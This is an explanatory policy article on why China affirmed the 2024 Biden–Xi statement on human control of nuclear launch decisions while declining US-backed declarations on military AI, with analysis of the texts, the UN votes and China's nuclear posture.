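# Why China accepted a nuclear human-control statement with the United States but stayed out of US-backed military AI declarations

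## What did China accept, and what did it leave unsigned?

Since 2023, governments have issued public statements on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). None is a treaty. Some cover every military use of AI, including payroll software, and others concern only nuclear weapons. The United States drafted one and endorsed two more before it began voting against such texts in 2025. China, the other leading AI power and also a nuclear-armed state, has accepted only some of them.

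Two of China's choices look hard to reconcile. In September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series it had begun with the Netherlands the year before. The summit ended with a non-binding text of 20 paragraphs, the Blueprint for Action, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). One paragraph has a clause on keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. AFP's news report *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) led with that clause and noted that China had not signed the Blueprint. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and both affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

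According to the White House transcript *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether and how Beijing's stance had changed since it refused the Seoul text. Sullivan replied that he could not speak to China's decision-making and that reporters would have to ask the Chinese.

According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), 96 countries sent representatives to Seoul and 61 endorsed the Blueprint. India and Israel, like China, did not endorse it, and the organisers had kept Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. China's decision to stay out was therefore not remarkable in itself, but it is odd that China then accepted a similar idea from the United States, its main rival and one of the Blueprint's endorsers.

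### Promises without signatures

A political commitment is a public but legally non-binding promise by a state. A government that breaks one may damage its reputation or lose trust, but it has not broken the law. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, write that the US-drafted Political Declaration neither changes nor adds to the legal obligations of the states that endorse it. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. Endorsing states do promise to apply its measures in their own armed forces, release appropriate information on how they do so, and keep meeting to discuss it.

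States "endorse" texts of this kind rather than ratifying them as they would a treaty. News reports often call this signing, but a country usually counts as an endorser if its name is on a published list, such as the one the U.S. State Department (2023) issued for the Political Declaration. These lists can grow. US Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and later that month Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the number at 47. A state that chooses to stay out can therefore still endorse the text later.

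The Blueprint closes by inviting states to join it as a whole. A government that liked the nuclear clause but disliked the paragraph on human involvement in every other use of military AI could not show this by endorsing. China's absence from the list of endorsers is therefore good evidence that it did not want the document as a whole, but poor evidence of what it thought of any one paragraph.

Nobody signed anything in Lima. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout. The American one is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), which the newsletter Pekingnology reprints below the Chinese foreign ministry's in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. Both readouts contain the sentence on nuclear weapons in almost the same words, which is why it can be called a Lima statement. Only the American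 readout includes a line on developing military AI prudently. The nuclear statement carries the authority of the two presidents, but it came with no list for other states to join, no reporting and no schedule of follow-up meetings on the nuclear point.

United Nations votes record a state's position in more detail than an endorsement does. The First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. A delegation can vote yes or no, abstain or stay away. It can also explain its vote and request a separate vote on a single paragraph, which no endorser could do in Seoul. In the 2025 session, delegations requested 160 votes on proposals or parts of proposals, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). These resolutions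 do not bind states either, even where the operative verb is "demands".

### Nuclear command and human control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack, inform leaders, and carry orders to nuclear forces. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch, analysts and computers judge whether the signs are real, leaders receive that judgement along with their options, and any order they give goes to the crews who control the weapons. AI could enter at any of these points. A president might personally decide to use nuclear weapons but do so because of a false warning produced by software. The UN General Assembly's Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists several such dangers, including shorter response times and misleading outputs, either of which could contribute to accidental or unauthorised use. The nuclear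 clauses differ in how much of this process they cover. The Lima statement covers the decision to use the weapons. The Seoul clause extends to the actions that inform the decision and carry it out, and the UN resolution extends to control and oversight of the NC3 systems themselves.

"Human control" has no agreed definition. Diplomats have debated it longest in the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that more than ten years of discussion have produced consensus that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but states still dispute how much control this requires. Some want "meaningful human control", which implies that a person is constantly analysing and deciding. Others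 hold that the right kind of involvement depends on the context. A compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", gained ground in 2025, but states disagree on whether international law already requires such control. For nuclear weapons, a minimum reading is that a person, rather than a program, decides to fire. This leaves open how much time the person needs and how well they must understand the information machines provide. A leader could satisfy this reading even if they approved a launch because of automation bias, which Steene and Jenks describe as the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendation without thought.

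### The texts from 2023 to 2026

| Text and date | Who drafted it (for REAIM texts, the summit hosts) | Where states agreed it | What it covers | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | The Netherlands | Invited summit, The Hague | Military AI in general; shared understanding more than action | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, February 2023, revised November 2023 | United States | Group of endorsing states; launched at the Hague summit | All military AI, from weapons to payroll; ten measures, no nuclear clause in the revised text | Has not endorsed |
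| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | South Korea, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom | Invited summit, Seoul | Military AI in general, with a nuclear clause | Attended, did not endorse |
| Lima statement, 16 November 2024 | China and the United States, in separate readouts | Leaders' meeting, Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed |
| UN resolution 80/58, 1 December 2025 | The Netherlands and South Korea | UN General Assembly | Military AI in general; sets up informal talks in Geneva | Neither opposed nor abstained |
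| UN resolution 80/57, 1 December 2025 | Austria and co-sponsors | UN General Assembly | Lethal autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| UN resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | Mexico | UN General Assembly | AI in NC3 | Abstained |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Spain | Invited summit, A Coruña | Military AI in general, no nuclear clause | Did not endorse |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | China and the United States; US oral account | Leaders' meeting, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Agreed, by the US account |

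The evidence for the last column is weaker on The Hague than on the Political Declaration, because press accounts conflict over whether China endorsed the Hague text. A Reuters story that ran as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that China stayed out in both 2023 and 2024, but it seems to conflate the two summits, since it attributes a single "blueprint for action" to both. DW, writing just after the Seoul summit, counted China among about 60 countries that backed the Hague text, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also lists it as a signatory. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* reported in 2023 that China and Russia were both missing from the list of countries endorsing the Political Declaration.

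Published sources imply that China abstained on the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), even though the preamble takes note of China's own affirmation in Lima. Mexico proposed the text, which passed the First Committee by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full General Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' summary of that meeting does not name the abstainers, but it names the nine opponents, and China is not one of them. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) states that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China very probably voted for resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, which received 167 votes in favour. The UN summary does not list the supporters,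 but it names everyone who opposed or abstained, and China is in neither group.

American policy changed over the same period. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, then voted against all three UN resolutions in December 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation objected that one of them could lead towards a global regime with centralised control over the technology. Two months later, in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), but the United States and China both declined. "US-backed" is therefore accurate for the 2023 and 2024 declarations, but not for the one from A Coruña.

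The Shenzhen talks are the least documented. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, relays what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after Xi's talks with Donald Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is much vaguer than a rule about military decisions. The two governments have put other AI matters in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the published list from their September 2026 summit. Its AI entry announces a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents but does not mention weapons.

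### Forum, authorship and narrowness

Three things could explain China's choices: the forum in which states agreed a text, who wrote it, and how much it covers. The forum may be a leaders' meeting, an invited summit, a group of endorsing states or a UN body. If the forum is the explanation, China should accept texts from bilateral talks or the UN and avoid those from invited summits and endorsers' groups, regardless of who wrote them or how much they cover. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada leans towards this view when it writes that China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West, although that objection is as much about who writes the agreements as about where they are agreed.

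Authorship means which states drafted and sponsored a text, and so get the credit for it and steer what follows. If authorship explains China's choices, China should accept texts it helped write and refuse those written by the United States and its partners, even at the UN and even when the text is short. DailyAI guessed that China's refusal of the Political Declaration had more to do with who wrote it than with its substance.

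Another possible explanation is that China's choice depends on how narrow a text is, meaning how few weapons, activities and duties it covers. If so, China would be willing to affirm a single sentence about nuclear launch in any setting and with any co-author, but would hold back from texts that cover the rest of its armed forces. Some observers cited by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suspect that China wants to build AI into its military as fast as it can and is wary of endorsing anything that might slow it down, which would fit this explanation.

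Comparing Lima with Seoul cannot settle which of these is right, because the two differ in all three respects. Lima was a meeting of two leaders, and China helped word a sentence about one decision. Seoul was an invited summit, run by South Korea and partly by Western states, and its text covered all of military AI. Cases where one thing changes and the others stay roughly fixed are more useful. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolution on military AI that China did not oppose, so the sponsors were much the same as in Seoul but the forum was different. The Hague and Seoul summits belong to the same series and had overlapping organisers, but China endorsed the looser Hague text and not the more detailed Seoul one.

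## What did Biden and Xi affirm in Lima, and how did they get there?

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons comes from a short passage on AI that the two governments published in three versions. One is in the White House readout. Another is in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), timestamped 08:28 on 17 November on the ministry's website. The third is in an account by the ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the ministry posted at 12:04 the same day to add context to its readout.

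| Point in the AI passage | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides have had a candid and constructive dialogue on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Need to address AI risks and improve AI safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Need for international cooperation and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
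| Need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes ("affirmed") | Yes ("stressed") | Yes ("affirmed") |
| Need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly | Yes | No | Yes |

All three accounts state the central point in the same words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The verb before this phrase varies, but the ministry used both verbs within a few hours, so the difference probably means little.

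The sentence does not mention AI, but the surrounding passage and US officials' descriptions connect it to AI. Some later reporting describes a broader commitment than either government did. For example, the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The overview includes all the points missing from the Chinese readout, in the same order as the American text, and presents them as "common understandings" between the presidents. So China had not refused to say anything about military AI beyond nuclear weapons, and the White House had not credited Xi with a view he did not hold, though the readout alone might suggest either. The matching order suggests that officials had agreed on the passage in advance and that the Chinese readout is a shortened version.

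When the ministry shortened the passage, it kept the sentence on nuclear weapons and dropped the one on military AI in general. Its reasons are unknown. An editor may have made the cut for length, or officials may have preferred to keep limits on military AI out of the main Chinese record.

In Lima, China affirmed a sentence that covers military AI as a whole, although it amounts to a promise to be careful and imposes hardly any duties. The sentence's breadth complicates the idea that China accepts only narrow texts.

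The nuclear sentence comes at the end of the main body of the Chinese readout, which the Lowy Institute sees as a possible sign of Chinese reluctance. This is weak evidence, because the AI passage also comes last among the joint understandings in the overview, and the nuclear sentence ends the readout's main body only because the sentence on military AI that would have followed it is missing. The history of the negotiations is better evidence of reluctance.

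### From Woodside to Lima

The Biden administration had wanted such a promise since at least June 2023. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports a speech in which Sullivan set out plans for a global accord that would bar AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop.

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), a Hong Kong newspaper had reported a few days earlier that the two were about to pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They announced no such pledge. Biden announced only that experts from the two countries would meet to discuss AI risk and safety.

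Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, which means work on it had begun by the time of Woodside. He says no agreement with the Chinese government is easy, but some American analysts had thought this one would be. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

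Sullivan gives two reasons for the delay. China is sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, a deal with Washington would reveal a difference between Russia and China. Both reasons are plausible, but they come from the American official with the most interest in showing that the result was hard to get. Neither Chinese account of Lima describes the negotiation.

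The expert talks took another six months to arrange. On 26 April 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold them within weeks (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*). On 2 May Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American statement that humans would always control nuclear weapons. Yet before the talks, a senior US official would not say whether the nuclear issue would have priority. The official expected a discussion of "the full range of risks", according to TechCentral.

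The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists American participants from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese participants came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side's list includes a defence ministry, which would be odd if nuclear command had been the main topic.

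The two governments described different priorities. The American statement refers to safe and trustworthy AI and to concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In its own account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China calls for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and protests against US restrictions on its AI sector. Its main grievance was export controls, the American limits on selling it advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

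Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) attributes the failure to a mismatch between the delegations, since the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks and China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The list of participants slightly weakens this explanation, because China's science and industry ministries also took part. Sullivan later conceded that the session produced no significant results, though he said both sides had identified areas of risk that needed more work.

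Sources conflict on whether China rejected the nuclear principle in Geneva. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that it had, citing Tarun Chhabra, the White House official who had co-led the US delegation. But the refusal appears only in the newspaper's paraphrase. The direct quotations from Chhabra only state the American position, that autonomous systems should not get near a launch decision and that all countries should sign up to this. Renshaw and Hunnicutt wrote in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, a Reuters report from Lima, that the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decision-making. The safest reading is that by June 2024 the United States had asked for the promise and China had not given it. China may have refused outright, but this is poorly documented.

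### The frozen arms control talks

Separate talks on arms control were going worse. Officials from the two countries had met in Washington on 6 November 2023, shortly before Woodside. A senior US official said afterwards that the Americans had learned nothing new about China's nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. The United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024), citing congressional testimony, reports that by mid-May 2024 China had given no substantive response to these proposals and had declined a second meeting.

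China then made the break official. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2024), Lin said China would hold off on a new round of nuclear talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the sales Washington had approved since the November meeting, including $300 million of spare parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. The State Department replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan made an arms race more likely.

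Reports on Lima tend not to separate China's resistance to arms control talks from its resistance to the human-control sentence. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, for instance, refers to months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks of any kind and adds that China had resisted a public declaration on AI. The ministry gave a reason for suspending the arms control talks, but neither its summary of Geneva nor its accounts of Lima explain why China waited a year to affirm human control or why it then agreed.

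At the same June conference where Chhabra spoke, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its arsenal but might be willing to talk about other nuclear matters, including AI. As he expected, the arms control talks stayed frozen while discussion of AI continued. Sullivan and Wang agreed in Beijing in late August to hold a second round of talks on AI, as Lim (2024) reported in *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*. Two weeks later, China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, so the August agreement did not mean that China had become more willing to endorse texts on military AI in general.

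On 24 October, three weeks before Lima, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) presented it as the first American strategy for using AI in national security and managing its risks. According to GZERO Media, the memorandum prohibits using AI to bypass existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. The United States had therefore already written into its own policy the principle it was asking China to affirm. It is unknown whether this helped persuade China, and the United States had declared human control of launches as its policy well before the memorandum.

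Biden and Xi had also met at Woodside, when the United States was already seeking the human-control promise, but that meeting ended without it. A bilateral forum was therefore not enough. The November 2023 arms control proposals suggest the same thing. They were also bilateral, but they would have required China to announce launches and answer a hotline, while the Lima sentence required no such steps. This gives some support to the explanation that China accepted the Lima statement because it was narrow. The comparison is imperfect, however, because arms control officials rather than presidents handled those proposals, and the dispute over Taiwan had strained that channel.

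### Sullivan's case for a small step

When a reporter in Lima asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House transcript. He described a long-term danger that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field.

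On this argument, the statement mattered mostly because the two governments had agreed on it. "You need to start somewhere," Sullivan said, and he called human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons a straightforward proposition to start from. The two countries had never made the statement together before, and MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that it was the first time China had made it at all.

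Sullivan also classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction rather than arms control. Arms control, he said, is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers the practices that help countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation. The distinction mattered to China, whose arsenal was growing quickly from a low base. Renshaw and Hunnicutt cite a Pentagon estimate that China had 500 operational warheads in 2023 and would likely pass 1,000 by 2030, against 1,770 deployed American warheads. Negotiations over numbers could have slowed that growth, whereas the Lima statement covers who decides to use the weapons and doesn't limit how many China has.

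Sullivan's case is weaker if neither government intended to automate a launch decision, because their agreement would then be little evidence that they could agree on something either of them wanted to do. Sullivan did not claim otherwise, saying that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps" and that whether China took any would be up to China.

### Why the occasion suited both presidents

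In Lima, China met the United States as a formal equal. Sullivan said the two sides take turns hosting, which he jokingly called "my turn, your turn". China had hosted in Bali in 2022 and the United States at Woodside, so it was China's turn in Lima, and Biden went to Xi's hotel. According to the spokesperson's overview, Xi met Biden "upon request", which presents Biden as the one who asked for the meeting.

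Xi also spoke about equality in Lima. The Chinese readout lists seven lessons from the previous four years of relations, including that neither country should try to remodel the other or suppress it from a "position of strength". Xi affirmed the human-control statement jointly with the US president, and China's foreign ministry published it, whereas in Seoul China could only have added its name to other states' text.

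The sentence applied equally to both countries, which probably made it easier for China to accept. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any US initiative that limits a capability as "a trap". If he is right, they would have had less reason to suspect a short sentence that applied to both countries than a long document with a follow-up process. But equal treatment cannot explain why the agreement came in Lima and not earlier at Woodside, where the presidents had also met on equal terms.

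Biden was now about to leave office. Donald Trump had won the election and would take over nine weeks later, on 20 January 2025. The Diplomat argues that initiatives launched under an outgoing president have little value and that both leaders were preparing for the transition. Biden wanted to make a case for his China policy and secure what he had gained. Xi wanted to set expectations for Trump, and said that China was ready to work with the new administration.

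Biden's departure made the statement less risky for China, because his administration had little time left to press for anything further. It also made the statement less useful as a bargain, since the next president might ignore it. When Sullivan was asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." An outgoing administration that wanted a visible result had reason to settle for one sentence, and China had little to lose by agreeing to it. No official on either side has said that this was the calculation, but it fits the dates better than the idea that China had begun to see AI as an urgent danger. China's accounts of the meeting show no sign of such a change.

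The sentence also came with other statements of mutual support. In all three accounts, it follows an acknowledgment that each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, so China received credit for its own diplomacy in the same passage. According to the Chinese readout, Biden also said that the two countries supported each other's bids to host summits in 2026, China for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and the United States for the G20.

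China did not get the relief from export controls that its delegation had pressed for in Geneva. Xi attacked the controls again in Lima, using the phrase "small yard, high fences", which is the Biden administration's own description of the policy. Sullivan said Biden had defended the controls and that his team would advise Trump's to keep them. Singer writes that the United States had already rejected a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024. As far as the public record shows, China accepted the nuclear sentence without any concession on the issue it cared about most, which suggests it did not think it was giving up much.

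### What the statement lacks

Without a joint text, each government controls its own version and can shorten it, as China did in its readout. This has caused no dispute over the nuclear sentence so far, but the two sides would have no common text to consult if one arose.

None of the accounts defines "human control", specifies where "the decision to use nuclear weapons" begins and ends, or provides a way for each country to check that the other is keeping its word. In his 2026 article, Sullivan acknowledges that any agreement on AI would be hard to verify. He writes that missiles and warheads have signatures that another country can detect and count, whereas it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything that one of them can do.

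The presidents endorsed continued communication in general, including between their armed forces, and the Lowy Institute reports that Sullivan expected military channels to fill in the detail. But none of the three accounts names a channel for the nuclear sentence or gives a date for the second round of AI talks, which Sullivan and Wang had agreed in August to hold.

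## How much did the nuclear sentence bind China?

The Lima sentence binds China only if it rules out something China might otherwise do. That depends on how much of the launch process counts as "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and on what China was already doing with its nuclear forces. Two other texts apply the same principle to more of the launch process, and either would have required more of China.

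### Three versions of the principle

The Seoul Blueprint's nuclear clause was already two years old when China declined to endorse the document. It comes from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted on 29 July 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three governments promised that, "consistent with long-standing policy", they would keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The promise does not mention AI. It is one of nine listed practices, which also include procedures to give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis.

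The three governments presented the list as a way of carrying out a statement on preventing nuclear war, which the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had issued that January. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says China had promoted that statement. But China did not co-write the list, and it had reasons not to associate itself with it, whatever it thought about human control. The working paper condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also called for a halt to production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium in warheads) and encouraged other states to publish their nuclear doctrine, budgets and modernisation plans.

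The wording then spread through US-backed texts. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) traces it from the working paper to the first version of the Political Declaration in 2023. The United States later removed it from the declaration. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. The REAIM summit in Seoul repeated the wording almost exactly and added that it did not affect the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

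In resolution 80/23, on AI in NC3, the UN General Assembly applies the principle to systems as well as decisions. It demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, whether or not they contain AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that explain how they put this into practice and affirm that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asks them to inform other states about these measures voluntarily, as far as national security allows. The preamble mentions both the Lima sentence and the three-power formula, but attributes the formula only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States co-wrote it.

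The Lima statement is also a weaker commitment than the 2022 text. In 2022 the three governments wrote "we will maintain", a promise about their own forces. In Lima the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain" human control, without naming either country's forces. That sentence is closer to a shared principle than to a pledge, though each president presumably meant to include his own forces.

American policy is still broader than the Lima sentence. Kimball quotes the US report to the 2026 NPT review conference, in which the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The United States therefore accepted less in Lima than it had already promised on its own. Neither government has said whether the Americans asked for the broader wording and China refused it.

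### From a missile warning to a launch order

Suppose that during a crisis, infrared satellites detect heat from several rocket launches. An AI system classifies them as nuclear missiles heading for the country's silos. A second AI system compares possible responses and ranks an immediate counterstrike first. The country's leader reads the list and chooses the counterstrike. An automated network then authenticates the order, finds working communication links and sends it to the missile crews.

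| Step | Lima sentence | Three-power formula, repeated in Seoul | UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system classifies the warning | Outside, on a plain reading | Inside, if the warning is "critical" to informing the leader | Inside, if warning systems count as part of NC3 |
| A second system ranks responses | Outside, on a plain reading | Inside, if the ranking is "critical" to informing the leader | Inside, if planning software counts as part of NC3 |
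| The leader decides | Inside | Assumed more than stated | Inside |
| An automated network sends the order | Unclear; the decision may already be over | Inside, as part of "executing" | Inside, as a communications system |

Only the leader's choice clearly falls within the Lima sentence. China and the United States could both let software classify warnings and rank responses without departing from it. But a leader with two minutes and one machine-made recommendation arguably does not really control the decision, and the wording leaves open whether the sentence indirectly covers those earlier steps as well.

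The three-power formula covers more than Lima does, but "critical" and "involvement" are open to interpretation. A government could claim that an AI warning is not critical as long as radar operators check it independently. "Involvement" could mean an analyst who studies the raw signal or an officer who clicks to pass on the result. The formula also addresses the decision itself less directly, because it covers the actions that inform a decision and carry it out, and assumes that people make the "sovereign" decision in between.

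Whether the UN resolution covers all four steps depends on what counts as NC3. Mennesson and Harjani include systems for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and executing commands, which would cover all four. But the resolution does not define NC3, and a government could argue that a satellite serving all its armed forces is not a nuclear system. Mennesson and Harjani also ask what would qualify as "oversight". It could mean that a person must approve each step, or that a person watches the system and can interrupt it.

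A standing order is a harder case. Suppose the leader had decided years earlier that the network should launch automatically if sensors detected nuclear explosions on national territory and nobody in the capital responded. A government could argue that this satisfies the Lima sentence, since a person made the decision in advance. That argument would be much weaker under the three-power formula, because nobody would take part in carrying out the launch. Such a system would also be hard to reconcile with the UN wording against systems that initiate decisions autonomously. There is no public evidence that China has or wants one, but the example shows that the Lima sentence is open to interpretation even on its main subject, the decision to use nuclear weapons.

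All three versions allow extensive use of AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data. Kimball wants to go further than any of the three texts by physically disconnecting early-warning AI from the authority to launch and keeping AI out of the selection of nuclear targets.

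### No first use and central command

China's declared nuclear policy already gave it less reason to automate launch decisions. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and a country that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating has less need for speed than one that plans to fire on warning. But the pledge covers only when China may use its weapons, not who makes the decision, which is the subject of the Lima sentence. A government could keep the pledge and still let a machine order the retaliation.

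Analysts disagree about how much to trust the no-first-use policy. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025), then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab, looked for five signs that China might be abandoning the policy. Two were present. By 2024 China had an estimated 24 warheads mounted on missiles, and its missile force was holding high-alert drills. Both changes could equally serve faster retaliation. Cheng found no evidence of the other three: exercises that rehearse a first strike, official statements that omit the policy, and growing calls from Chinese writers to drop it. In their exercises, Chinese missile crews practise operating amid radioactive contamination after an enemy nuclear strike.

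A Chinese military text from 2004, however, lists conventional attacks on nuclear facilities or major cities among the situations in which China might lower its threshold for nuclear threats. Cheng reports one view that the passage is a bluff to deter such attacks, and notes that the text also upholds no first use. Cheng concludes that China follows no first use in its doctrine and operations but would probably consider abandoning it if the regime's survival were at stake.

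Some claims that China's policy is changing rely on more inference. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, cited a CNN report on a covert low-yield nuclear test that US intelligence believes China carried out in June 2020. It suggested that the suspected test and China's wider nuclear build-up might mean China was moving beyond no first use. But low-yield weapons can also be used to retaliate, and according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), China probably wants them for limited nuclear counterstrikes against military targets. The department also believes China increasingly wants its nuclear forces to deter outside involvement in a conventional war, which it sees as in tension with China's continued reaffirmation of no first use.

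China also describes its command over the weapons as highly centralised. In the white paper, its State Council Information Office says units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that China normally stores warheads, missiles and launchers separately, though it rotates some missile battalions through ready-to-launch status. Separate storage makes it hard for a local commander, or a faulty program, to fire a nuclear missile. This safeguard weakens as China mounts more warheads on missiles in peacetime.

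Cheng infers that Xi would be reluctant to give anyone else advance authority to launch, because he has concentrated power in his own hands and seems to doubt the reliability of his armed forces. Xi's purges support this reading. The Department of Defense reports that he removed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, and brought in senior officers from the navy and air force.

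The Lima sentence probably matched what Xi already wanted, because a leader who will not let a general decide on a launch is unlikely to let a program decide. But a leader who doubts his officers' loyalty might welcome an automated network that carries his order straight to the launchers once he has decided to launch, since it would need fewer officers. This is a possibility and not a reported Chinese plan, but the Lima sentence would do little to prevent it.

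### A larger force with less time to decide

China's nuclear forces have changed considerably since it could rely on a slow response. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts the arsenal at an estimated 620 warheads, up from about 290 in 2019, and counts some 320 new silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar number of warheads and reports that more are in production. The Department of Defense put the total in the low 600s through 2024 and found that production had slowed, but it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

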